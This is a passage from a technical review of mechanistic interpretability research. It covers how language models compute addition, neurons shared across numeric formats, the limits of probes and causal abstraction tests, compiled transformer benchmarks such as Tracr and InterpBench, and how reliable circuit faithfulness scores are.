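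None of these sums involved carrying, so they could not show whether the model uses school addition or a column rule that ignores carries. To test this, Baeumel and colleagues copied the units activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, into 347 + 231. If the units circuit passed on its carry, the answer would change from 578 to 582, but the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. School addition requires sending the carry to the tens, which the units circuit evidently doesn't do. The model can add numbers that need carries, so it must work them out somewhere else.

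### One mechanism or four?

The four accounts divide the work in similar ways.

| Account | Source of the 5 in 95 | Source of the 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of heuristics | neurons for remainders | neurons for ranges |
| Helix | circles of period 2, 5 and 10 | circle of period 100 |
| Two paths | lookup of 6 + 9 | rough sum near 92 |
| Digit circuits | units circuit | tens circuit and a carry from elsewhere |

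A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could appear in all four rows. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a remainder rule, Kantamneni and Tegmark as part of the circle of period 10, and Baeumel and colleagues as part of the units circuit. Baeumel and colleagues inspected the strongest neurons in their circuits and found the expected pattern, with a neuron for even results in the units circuit and one for results between 900 and 999 in the hundreds circuit. They describe this check as small and qualitative.

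The best evidence that the accounts overlap is in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, where Feucht, Haklay and colleagues isolated 28 neurons in one MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Removing these neurons lowered accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while removing all the others in that layer lowered it only to 86. Each of the 28 fires at regular intervals as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and writes to the circle with the same period. A single neuron looks like a rule about remainders, but the neurons that share a period together produce a vector whose angle gives the sum's position on that circle.

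The neurons also explain some errors. Two of them track whether the sum is odd or even, and removing just those two shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours. The same neurons handle questions about months, so Feucht and colleagues could copy the internal sum from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt. The model then answered 14, but sometimes 114, which is at the same point as 14 on all of these circles. When the model got a months question wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied value still gave the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the result into a month, which its answer alone would not have shown.

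So in this model, the heuristics and the helix are probably neuron-level and overall descriptions of the same mechanism. However, *Arithmetic in the Wild* examined the addition step in only one model, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama than in their other two models.

The accounts still differ on how models compute the tens digit. Adding entire numbers on the circle of period 100 handles carrying automatically, as does the rough estimate in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A separate tens circuit has to add the tens digits, such as 3 and 5, and then add the carried 1. To decide between these accounts, researchers could look for a component that tracks only whether the last digits sum to 10 or more, and check whether switching it on or off changes the tens digit by one.

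A model may also use more than one method. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) interprets the addition circuits as several interacting mechanisms that share a single label. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) likewise notes that exact and heuristic computations may coexist in one model. That paper defines its heuristics from the task before examining any neurons, whereas Nikankin and colleagues derived theirs from the neurons' activity. This difference affects what "heuristic" means. A set of remainder and range rules that together give the right answer for every pair of numbers computes addition exactly, however crude each rule is.

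### The same sums in symbols, code and words

Someone who can add 36 and 59 can usually also work out "thirty-six plus fifty-nine". If a model has learned a general procedure for addition, it should use that procedure however the question is written. Two papers from 2026 tested whether models use the same neurons across formats.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested three Llama models on arithmetic written as bare symbols, Python code and word problems. Format made a large difference to some scores. Llama 3 8B got 96.9 per cent of multiplications right in code but only 75.4 per cent in symbols. Naganna and colleagues identified the most important neurons for each format and kept those that appeared in all three. In the later layers, these shared neurons performed most of the computation. Removing them harmed performance much more than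 removing the same number of random neurons.

Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model solved in code or words but not in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 per cent of the errors in addition and subtraction, while copying those of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit rather than from different circuits.

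The copying experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The neurons are in the second half of the network, where the model produces its answer, so their activations in a successful run largely contain the answer. Suppose a model correctly answers 95 when a problem is written in code but answers 85 when it is written in symbols. Copying the activations that produce 95 into the symbol run would correct the mistake even if the model had used a completely different procedure for symbols. The experiment shows that the formats share a way of expressing the answer, but they may not share a way of computing it.

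A more direct test is whether each neuron has the same role in every format. Naganna and colleagues used Nikankin and colleagues' method to classify the shared neurons separately for symbols, code and words. The table gives the share of neurons in Llama 3 8B that had the same classification in all three formats, and the share expected if the labels were shuffled.

| Operation | Identical in all three formats | Expected by chance |
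|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% |

The agreement is clearly not due to chance, but it averages only 30.6 per cent. Identical classification is a strict standard, because a neuron can have several labels and fails if any one of them changes. By a more lenient measure, an average of 64 per cent of the labels a neuron had in any of the three formats applied in all three. Naganna and colleagues call the computation "largely form-invariant". That seems fair for addition, but for the other operations most neurons changed at least part of their role.

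### Predicting errors from shared circuits

De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, asked whether shared neurons can predict which problems a model will get right. They tested 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 2,000 problems. Each problem adds or subtracts two or three numbers of two or three digits, and half involve carrying. They gave the models every problem in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words, after one worked example in the same format.

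To find a circuit, de Varda and colleagues compared each problem with a version that swapped plus and minus, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. They then used attribution patching to estimate how much each MLP neuron at the last position contributed to the model's preference for its answer to the first problem over its answer to the second. They used the model's own answers, right or wrong, because using the correct answers would identify neurons that could produce them rather than the neurons the model actually used. The circuit for each format was the 1 per cent of neurons with the highest average scores. Since the two versions contain the same numbers, the circuit may include some neurons that respond only to whether the 
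problem is addition or subtraction.

Overlap here is the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in either.

| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

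An overlap of 0.145 means about a quarter of the neurons in each circuit are also in the other. Two random selections of this size would share about 1 per cent. Comparing with the circuit for an unrelated task would be a stricter test, since Li and Subramani found that some components recur in almost everything a model does.

Formats with more overlap had higher accuracy, and models with more overlap were more accurate in English and Spanish. But with only 13 models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the English correlation is wide, from about 0.34 to 0.92. Several of the models are also different sizes of the same design, so a general improvement with size could raise both overlap and accuracy.

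The predictions for individual problems are based on far more data. For each problem in words, de Varda and colleagues added up the attribution scores of the neurons in the digit circuit. This total, which they call loading, was higher for problems that the model solved. The correlation was significant in 12 of the 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian, with medians of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29. The result held when they patched the neurons directly, which avoids the approximation in attribution patching. The model more often solved the problems on which the patch restored more of the original preference, and random neurons predicted success much less well.

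The model almost always got the problem wrong when loading was low, and was more likely to be right when loading was high but could still fail. De Varda and colleagues take this to mean that using the digit circuit is necessary but not sufficient for a correct answer. But failure could have been easier to predict than success partly because the problems were hard. A model with the median accuracy would get 64 per cent of problems wrong in English and 93 per cent in Italian, so predicting failure every time would be right that often. Outcomes also have to become less certain as accuracy rises from zero towards 50 per cent, whatever measure researchers use to sort the problems.

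The link between loading and accuracy does not depend on this imbalance. For Llama 3.1 8B, de Varda and colleagues chose problems so that the model was right on exactly 80 per cent in each format, and the correlations were still between 0.30 and 0.38. With accuracy matched, a circuit from any one format predicted accuracy in the other three. But a circuit taken only from digit problems the model got wrong barely predicted accuracy.

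In the same model, they compared loading with simpler predictors. The strongest was answer entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In English, entropy accounted for 11.9 per cent of the variation in correctness and loading for 11.0 per cent. In Spanish the figures were 20.4 and 5.3 per cent, and in Italian 11.1 and 6.0 per cent. Loading did at least as well as two probes trained to predict correctness, and it added some information beyond entropy. But someone who only wanted to know which answers to distrust could use entropy, which can be computed without access to the model's neurons.

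De Varda and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know which procedure the shared neurons carry out. As with the attention heads that predicted which bracket rule a network follows, a good prediction isn't enough to establish what the components do. The overlap would be high whether a model used the same bag of heuristics for digits and words or used school addition for both.

### Values that are present but not used

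Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, show how misleading probes for an algorithm's intermediate values can be without causal tests. They did not study a language model. They trained small transformers with 10 layers to find one digit of a number N written in base B, where D gives the digit's position, counting from zero on the right. The textbook formula is

answer = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B.

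For N = 200, B = 6 and D = 1, the steps are 6¹ = 6, then 200/6 ≈ 33.3, which rounds down to 33, and then 33 mod 6 = 3. This is correct because 200 in base 6 is 532, whose middle digit is 3.

The networks got 99.83 per cent of held-out problems right, and linear probes could recover each step of the formula. At the token for D, a probe for B^D explained all of the variation and a probe for the quotient N/B^D explained 96 per cent. The same kind of probe applied directly to N, B and D explained only 25 and 50 per cent. From these results alone, a researcher could reasonably conclude that the network computes the power, then the quotient, and sends it to the positions that produce the answer.

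Darade and Thorat tested this by replacing the information that the answer positions receive from D's position with the corresponding information from a second problem, which differed in only one of the three inputs. If the answer positions received the quotient from there, a different N or B should have changed the answer, but it never did. When the second problem had a different D, the network gave that problem's answer 99.84 per cent of the time. The answer positions therefore use the information from D's position only to select which digit to output, although the quotient is also present there. A search for the connections that matter found that information about N, B and D mostly travels separately and is combined only where the network writes its answer.

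The network might still carry out the textbook steps at the answer positions, which Darade and Thorat did not analyze in detail. They claim only that this route does not pass on the values their probes found. The evidence from language models is stronger than evidence from probes alone, because altering the helix, the last-digit feature or the 28 neurons changed the models' answers.

Darade and Thorat also ran their probes on the same networks before training, when the weights were still random. The probes could already decode the intermediate values to a substantial degree, in some cases nearly as well as after training.

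## Untrained networks that pass: how much a match with an algorithm proves

Darade and Thorat found that probes can detect an algorithm's intermediate values even in a network with random weights. Causal abstraction is a more demanding test because changing those values must also have the effects that the algorithm predicts. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that random networks can pass this test too if the method used to locate the values is flexible enough.

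### Swapping one value in an algorithm and a network

Causal abstraction treats the algorithm and the network alike, as sets of variables that each depend on earlier ones. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing the network's internal values has the same effect as making the corresponding change to the algorithm's variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, express this condition as

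τ(Run(N after i)) = Run(A after ω(i)),

where N is the network, A is the algorithm and i is a change to the network's values. The map τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates the change. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement doesn't show where in the network each variable is. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, therefore gives each variable its own group of neurons.

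A common test case is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have also used to study abstract reasoning in infants and animals. Given four objects a, b, c and d, the answer is true if both pairs match (a = b and c = d) or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that does this for inputs of 0 and 1. Its first layer has four units:

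h1 = ReLU(a − b), h2 = ReLU(b − a), h3 = ReLU(c − d), h4 = ReLU(d − c).

The left pair matches when h1 and h2 are equal, and the right pair matches when h3 and h4 are. With p = h1 + h2 and q = h3 + h4, the remaining layers compute

y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)),

and the network answers true when y is zero.

In an interchange intervention, the tester runs the algorithm or the network on one input (the base) but gives a variable the value it would have on another input (the source). The table shows one such swap in each.

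| Run | Left pair matches | Right pair matches | Algorithm's answer | h1, h2 | h3, h4 | y | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 1, 1, 0, 0 | yes | yes | true | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | true |
| Source: 1, 0, 0, 1 | no | no | true | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | true |
| Base, with the left result from the source | no | yes | false | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | false |

Both inputs give true, but the swap gives false, so the network can't have just copied the source's answer. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. If half the predicted answers are true, guessing scores 50 per cent. The swaps use only values that arise on actual inputs, so they test less than constructive abstraction requires. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) proves that passing them all amounts to constructive abstraction restricted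 to certain states.

### Learning where a network stores a variable

A network that learns a task from examples rarely stores each variable in its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that an earlier study of hierarchical equality found no match with the algorithm when it assigned neurons directly to variables, but found one after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer.

Suppose a network stores a variable as the sum of two neurons' values. The values are 3 and 1 on the base input and 2 and 6 on the source, so the tester wants to replace a sum of 4 with a sum of 8. Copying only the first neuron would give a sum of 3, and copying only the second would give 9. If the tester describes the pair by its sum and difference instead, the sum can change to 8 while the difference stays at 2, which makes the values 5 and 3. Apart from a scaling factor, this change of coordinates is a rotation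 by 45 degrees.

Distributed alignment search learns a suitable rotation by gradient descent. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many of the rotated coordinates, k, should hold the variable. For each pair of inputs, the method rotates both activations, copies the k coordinates from source to base, undoes the rotation and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation to make the algorithm's predicted answer more likely. *Arithmetic in the Wild* notes that the network's weights stay fixed. Finally, the researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

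The method trains the map to produce the predicted answers, so a high score may come partly from what the map itself learned, as with a flexible probe. If the map is a rotation, its learning can add little to the score, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation.

### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues proved that, with no limit on the map, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text and digital images, and that different inputs produce different activations in every layer. It also assumes that for every layer and every possible answer, some activation leads to that answer. Finally, the network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.

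The proof constructs a map that works like a lookup table. Each input has a distinct activation, so the map can give every new coordinate a number that identifies the whole input. The coordinate for "left pair matches" then encodes a, b, c and d, although a and b are enough to determine whether the pair matches. If the tester swaps nothing, undoing the map restores the original activation and the network gives its usual correct answer.

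A swap creates a combination of coordinates that no single input produces, so the map can convert it back into any unused activation. The construction uses one that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. For the swap in the table, that would be an activation that makes the network answer false. The map carries out the algorithm, so the match is no evidence of how the network gets its answers.

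### Random networks that score 100 per cent

The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, so Sutter and colleagues' experiments on untrained networks are separate evidence. Instead of rotations, they used reversible neural networks, which can distort the activations in complicated ways that can be undone exactly. With the most complex of these reversible networks, a randomly initialised three-layer network scored over 80 per cent on hierarchical equality in the best of five runs.

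They also tested language models on indirect object identification, the task of naming the person who receives something, as in the earlier example where John gives Mary a bottle of milk. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. The algorithm then outputs the other name.

The models came from the Pythia family and had between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task in training. With a non-linear map at the middle layer, models of every size scored 100 per cent before training. The two smallest scored lower after full training than with random weights.

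Random weights still preserve information about the input, and some activations still produce each name, so a flexible map can supply the steps in between. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out, and the untrained network fails the task. The perfect score therefore doesn't make the algorithm a full causal abstraction of that network, which would also require the right answers without intervention. Checking accuracy without swaps would exclude these networks, but not a network that gets the right answers by some other procedure, which is the case the theorem covers.

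The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored close to 100 per cent at every stage, including before training, so its score did not show when the model began to learn. The scores for rotations rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and were close to perfect only when the model was fully trained.

### What the theorem leaves standing

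The theorem doesn't apply to rotations, because a rotation can't act as a lookup table. It therefore doesn't weaken experiments that copied a few directions of a network's activations, such as Zhang and Li's on permutations. But results with rotations assume that networks store variables in straight directions. On hierarchical equality, rotations scored much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggested that the third layer no longer held the separate results for the two pairs. With non-linear maps, the drop disappeared.

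This is the dilemma in the paper's title. A researcher who allows only rotations may miss variables that a network stores in another form, and small recurrent networks store sequences non-linearly. Allowing more complex maps makes a match easier to find, but researchers haven't agreed on how complex a map can be. Geiger and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, which is some reason to prefer rotations for those models. But even rotations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they may also learn part of the task.

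The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but gradient descent may not find it, even when the maps allowed are very flexible. One algorithm that Sutter and colleagues tested on hierarchical equality copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. It scored about 50 per cent with every kind of map, although further experiments suggested that the network does retain the first object.

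Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, physical systems trivially implement computations. They accept the theorem and are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm, since the map lets a researcher control the network's answers. But they deny that every such implementation explains how the network works.

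They illustrate this with a circuit that checks whether a equals b and separately computes the whole answer from a, b, c and d in one step. It never checks whether c equals d, but a translator can recover that result by comparing the circuit's two values, which agree exactly when c equals d. Under this translation, the circuit implements the obvious algorithm, although setting "left pair matches" to a new value also requires rewriting how the circuit computes its answer.

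Geiger and colleagues propose that a good explanation should also predict what happens on new inputs. If a child has learned the general algorithm from pictures of shapes and faces, the same algorithm should work for arrows pointing up or down. There is no reason to expect this of an arbitrary map. Sutter and colleagues' results partly support the proposal, since their map for indirect object identification scored poorly on sentences with names absent from its training data. But their high scores on hierarchical equality came from held-out examples, so a strict enough test needs inputs that differ systematically from the training data.

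A simple precaution is to repeat the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network, with the same layer, type of map and number of examples. If the trained network scores 95 per cent and the copy 94, the flexibility of the map is enough to explain the result. If the copy scores 50, the result depends on something the network learned. The SQL network trained without schemas, with its 59 per cent pass rate, provides the same kind of baseline. It was a stricter control in one respect, because it had learned a shortcut that gave mostly right answers, and an untrained network can't show how easily a map would make such a network appear to follow the intended algorithm.

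### Many explanations for one small network

Even without a learned map, several incompatible explanations can fit the same network perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

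They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, each had 535.8 different interpretations as a set of logic gates, or about 45,500 in total. They then worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A).

When both inputs are true, "A or B" is true, but both intermediate values in the second formula are false, so the two algorithms go through different steps. Méloux and colleagues found 159 ways to match the algorithms to the network's neurons with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent, including some for each algorithm.

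XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from slight noise added in training, so the tests place few constraints on an explanation. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

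The same problem appeared in a larger network that had learned to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, or combining several kinds of test. They also consider accepting multiple explanations if each one lets researchers predict and control the network. How much the ambiguity matters depends on the question. Both XOR formulas are right for every input, so a tester can rule out a shortcut without choosing between them, but would need to choose to know which steps the network carries out.

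### The right rule with the wrong concepts

In a neurosymbolic system, a neural network turns an image into concepts, such as "pedestrian" or "red light", and fixed rules turn the concepts into a decision. The designers build in the rules, so we know the system applies them, but the network may not have learned the right concepts. In one driving benchmark, a model can confuse pedestrians with red lights and still correctly decide to stop, because both are reasons to stop. The mistake matters once another task uses the same concepts. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (Xu, 2026) studies when a system's rules allow such reasoning shortcuts, in which the system makes the right prediction from unintended concepts.

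One cause is symmetry in the rules. Suppose a rule requires two objects to have the same colour, shape and material. A network that labels every red object blue and every blue object red will still satisfy the rule whenever it should, so training on the rule's verdicts can't correct it. Swapping the network's internal colour values would also change the verdict exactly as the rule predicts, so an interchange intervention wouldn't reveal the mistake either. To find it, someone has to compare the network's concepts with labelled images.

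An earlier analysis by Takemura, Inoue and Nishino considered only relabellings that apply one permutation to a single shared set of values. Using it with colours, shapes and materials requires numbering all their values on a common scale. When Xu did this in the most direct way, 90.91 per cent of the pairs of valid solutions appeared to have no symmetry connecting them. The figure fell to zero when each attribute could have its own relabelling. The first result was an artefact, and the order of a list in a configuration file determined which shape appeared to differ from the others.

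Some reasoning shortcuts don't come from symmetry. Xu trained networks on arithmetic with handwritten digits, giving them the correct results but no labels for the digits. Across ten runs, networks got the result right but misread a digit in 94 cases. All 94 were products equal to zero, where one digit is 0 and misreading the other doesn't change the result. No such cases occurred at the 48 results for which symmetries connect all the valid combinations of digits.

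Symmetries accounted for about 70 per cent of the 94 cases. Reading 0 × 3 as 0 × 7 fits a relabelling that swaps 3 and 7, which never changes a product of zero. Reading it as 0 × 0 fits no relabelling, because swapping 3 and 0 would also turn 5 × 0 into 5 × 3. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of zero, all the shortcuts shifted from 0 to 7.

Many of the 94 may have been ordinary reading errors hidden by multiplication by zero. Xu used how often each network confused one digit with another to calculate that independent errors would produce 6.2 such cases per run. The actual average was 9.4. The structure of the rule explains where the shortcuts occur, and training seems to have made them about 50% more common.

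### Checking the steps as well as the answer

Interchange interventions compare only final answers. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) argue that a valid interpretation should also match the network's internal states, and they propose four axioms. They divide the network and the proposed algorithm into the same number of steps. One set of maps, α, converts the network's activations to symbols, and another, γ, converts symbols back to activations.

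| | The internal state matches | The final answer stays the same after a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| All steps so far | Prefix equivalence | Prefix replaceability |
| One step alone | Component equivalence | Component replaceability |

Prefix equivalence, for example, requires that for every step i,

Pr[α(network's state after step i) = algorithm's state after step i] ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is the permitted error rate. Testing each step alone isn't enough, because small errors can add up. If each of ten steps fails on 1 per cent of inputs, the whole sequence could fail on up to 10 per cent.

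Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that solves 2-SAT problems. Each problem is a list of conditions such as "x or y" and "y or not z", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies them all. An algorithm can solve these problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size, but the transformer, which was 99.76 per cent accurate, appears to use brute force. Its first layer groups the symbols into conditions. In the second layer, 34 neurons each respond to problems that particular assignments satisfy, and the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is strongly active. Brute force is practical here because the problems have at most five variables, and so at most 32 possible assignments.

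They compared two descriptions of the 34 neurons. The simple one lists choices for each neuron and predicts that the neuron will activate if any of them works. The detailed one uses decision trees, which can also represent choices that make a neuron less active. The table gives upper limits on the error rates, at 95 per cent confidence.

| | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Description gets the neurons' state wrong | 30.9% | 18.2% |
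| Replacing the neurons' state changes the final answer | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The simple description is better when judged by its effect on the answers, but much worse at predicting what happens inside the network. An output test alone would have favoured the less accurate account. The errors in the first row are less severe than they look, because a prediction counts as wrong if even one of the 34 neurons differs. If errors were independent across neurons, a rate of 18.2 per cent would mean each neuron is wrong only about 0.6 per cent of the time.

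The low rates in the second row depend partly on how γ writes the symbols. α counts a neuron as active if its value is above 0.5, but Palumbo and colleagues had to set active neurons to 2 when γ wrote them back. Without this boost, the replacements changed 13.5 per cent of answers for the simple lists and 24.9 per cent for the decision trees.

They also tested Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition. The original evidence for it covered individual steps but not sequences of them. The account passed all four axioms, with an error rate of at most 0.03 per cent. However, the middle step passed only when they treated two internal states as equal if both had the same effect on everything that followed. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the states never matched. The looser comparison makes the test of internal states more like a test of answers.

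Sutter and colleagues' argument also applies to the axioms. If α and γ can be any functions, α can map the activations for each input to the state the algorithm would be in, and γ can map each state to an activation that leads to the right answer. Any algorithm would then satisfy the axioms for a network that solves the task and gives different inputs different activations. In the 2-SAT study, both maps are simple, mostly averages and fixed thresholds, which leaves little room for such a lookup. For modular addition, Palumbo and colleagues learned linear maps from data, and fitting the same kind of maps to an untrained network would show how much of the match they could produce by themselves.

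## Networks with known circuits: checking the scores used to judge circuits

Untrained networks can show that a test is too lenient. Researchers can also build a network that is known to run a particular algorithm and check whether the test detects it. Saldyt and Kambhampati's compiled graph networks were of this kind. Collections of such networks now exist for transformers, and researchers have used them to check the methods that search for circuits and the scores used to choose the best circuit.

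### From a program to a transformer

The networks start as programs in RASP, a small language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). Its instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. A "select" chooses which positions each position reads from, and an "aggregate" averages the values at those positions. Together, they correspond to an attention head.

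This program calculates what fraction of the symbols so far are x:

is_x = (tokens == "x")

prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)

frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)

The table traces it on the input x a c x.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions selected | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns such programs into transformer weights. The compiler represents the program as a graph of operations and works out which values each one can produce. It then translates each operation into an MLP or an attention head and assigns it to a layer. It gives every variable its own part of the residual stream and finally fills in the weight matrices. For this program, the residual stream has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve describe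 the input, one holds is_x and one holds frac_prevs. The first MLP writes is_x and the second attention layer writes frac_prevs. The other two layers do nothing and are there only because a transformer alternates attention and MLPs.

Even limited training can change how a known network works. Lindner and colleagues also compiled a program into a network that sorts a list by counting how many numbers are smaller than each one, then trained a compression of the network's residual stream into fewer dimensions, leaving all other weights fixed. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original's. It had begun to store each number's target place as a single quantity, whereas the original used a separate slot for each place.

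### Retraining a network without losing its circuit

Unlike trained networks, compiled networks have mostly zero weights and variables that never overlap, so a search method could find their circuits easily and still fail on an ordinary network. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained more ordinary-looking transformers to have the same circuits. Their collection, *InterpBench*, has 86 networks, 85 of them based on RASP programs and one on a simplified circuit for indirect object identification.

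They assigned each step of the program to a part of the new network and trained the network to meet three conditions at once: it had to give the right answer, swapping an assigned part's value between two inputs had to produce the effect the program predicts, and swapping any other part's value had to have no effect.

An earlier training method lacked the third requirement. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2. One part computes this, and two spare parts add x and −x to the output. The spare parts cancel, so the network is always right, and replacing the assigned part's value with its value for another input changes the output as predicted. But for x = 1, giving the first spare part its value for x = 4 changes the output from 5 to 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. In networks trained by the earlier method, Gupta and colleagues found parts outside the intended circuit that affected the output in this way.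 With the third requirement, such effects almost disappeared, and the weights were still distributed much as in an ordinary network.

The circuits are less certain under other interventions. In a network that compares counts of opening and closing brackets, setting one part outside the circuit to zero changed every output. When Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with averages in the retrained frac_prevs network, no output stayed within 0.05 of its original value, and 84 per cent stayed within 0.25, a generous margin for a fraction between 0 and 1. The researchers suggest that replacing many parts at once pushes the network into states it never normally reaches. For 69 networks added later, they swapped random groups of parts outside the circuit together during training, which also makes those parts less likely to back one another up.

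Testing on networks with known circuits can answer questions that hand-found circuits leave open. One example is the comparison of two methods for finding circuits. ACDC removes connections one at a time and checks each removal by patching, while subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which parts to keep. An earlier comparison based largely on hand-found circuits did not show which was better, but ACDC was clearly better on 16 InterpBench networks. Plain attribution patching did poorly, while a version that averages gradients over several inputs did about as well as ACDC.

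This ranking may not carry over to other networks. Gradients in the InterpBench networks were very small, possibly because Gupta and colleagues trained the networks until every swap gave the right result. Such small gradients would handicap methods that depend on them. The networks are also tiny, and each runs a single algorithm, while a language model uses the same parts for many tasks. Lindner and colleagues treat compiled networks as a minimum test, and a method that passes can find a circuit when the network has a single clean one.

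### When the worse circuit gets the better score

A search method usually proposes many circuits and keeps the one with the highest faithfulness score. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues asked whether the higher-scoring of two circuits of the same size is also the better one. Size matters because a larger circuit tends to preserve more behaviour simply by keeping more of the network.

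They measured two things for each circuit. The faithfulness score, F, compares the probabilities that the circuit and the whole network give to each possible output, averaged over 100 prompts:

F = −average KL(network, circuit).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the probabilities match and grows as they diverge, so a higher F is better. The second measure, Q, is the share of answers on 100 other prompts for which the circuit agrees with the network, including the network's mistakes. A score misranks a better circuit B and a worse circuit W when

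Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B).

For Q, Geng and colleagues always replaced the signals outside the circuit with values from a run on another prompt (resampling). They tried resampling, averages and zeros for F.

They used ten InterpBench networks and four tasks in pretrained language models: indirect object identification, completing Python documentation, predicting acronyms, and Greater-Than. Greater-Than comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 32. Hanna and colleagues found a circuit whose final MLPs make such numbers more likely. For this task, Q counts any later year as correct.

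To test the score without a search method, Geng and colleagues randomly edited the known or published circuits. In each edit, they removed between one connection and three-quarters of the circuit and added the same number of connections from elsewhere in the network. For acronyms, they exchanged whole attention heads instead. They made up to 30 edits of each size. The table shows how often F misranked two edited circuits in the pretrained models.

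| Task | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

In the InterpBench networks, the rates under resampling ranged from 0.7 to 16.3 per cent.

With zeros, choosing a Greater-Than circuit by its score was worse than choosing at random. When the worse circuit had the higher F, its Q was about 26 points lower on average. When Geng and colleagues replaced half of the published circuit, the edited version still scored higher than the original in 26 of 30 cases. Those edited circuits were right about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 99.67 per cent for the original. Random two-digit endings would be right about half the time if the starting years were evenly spread.

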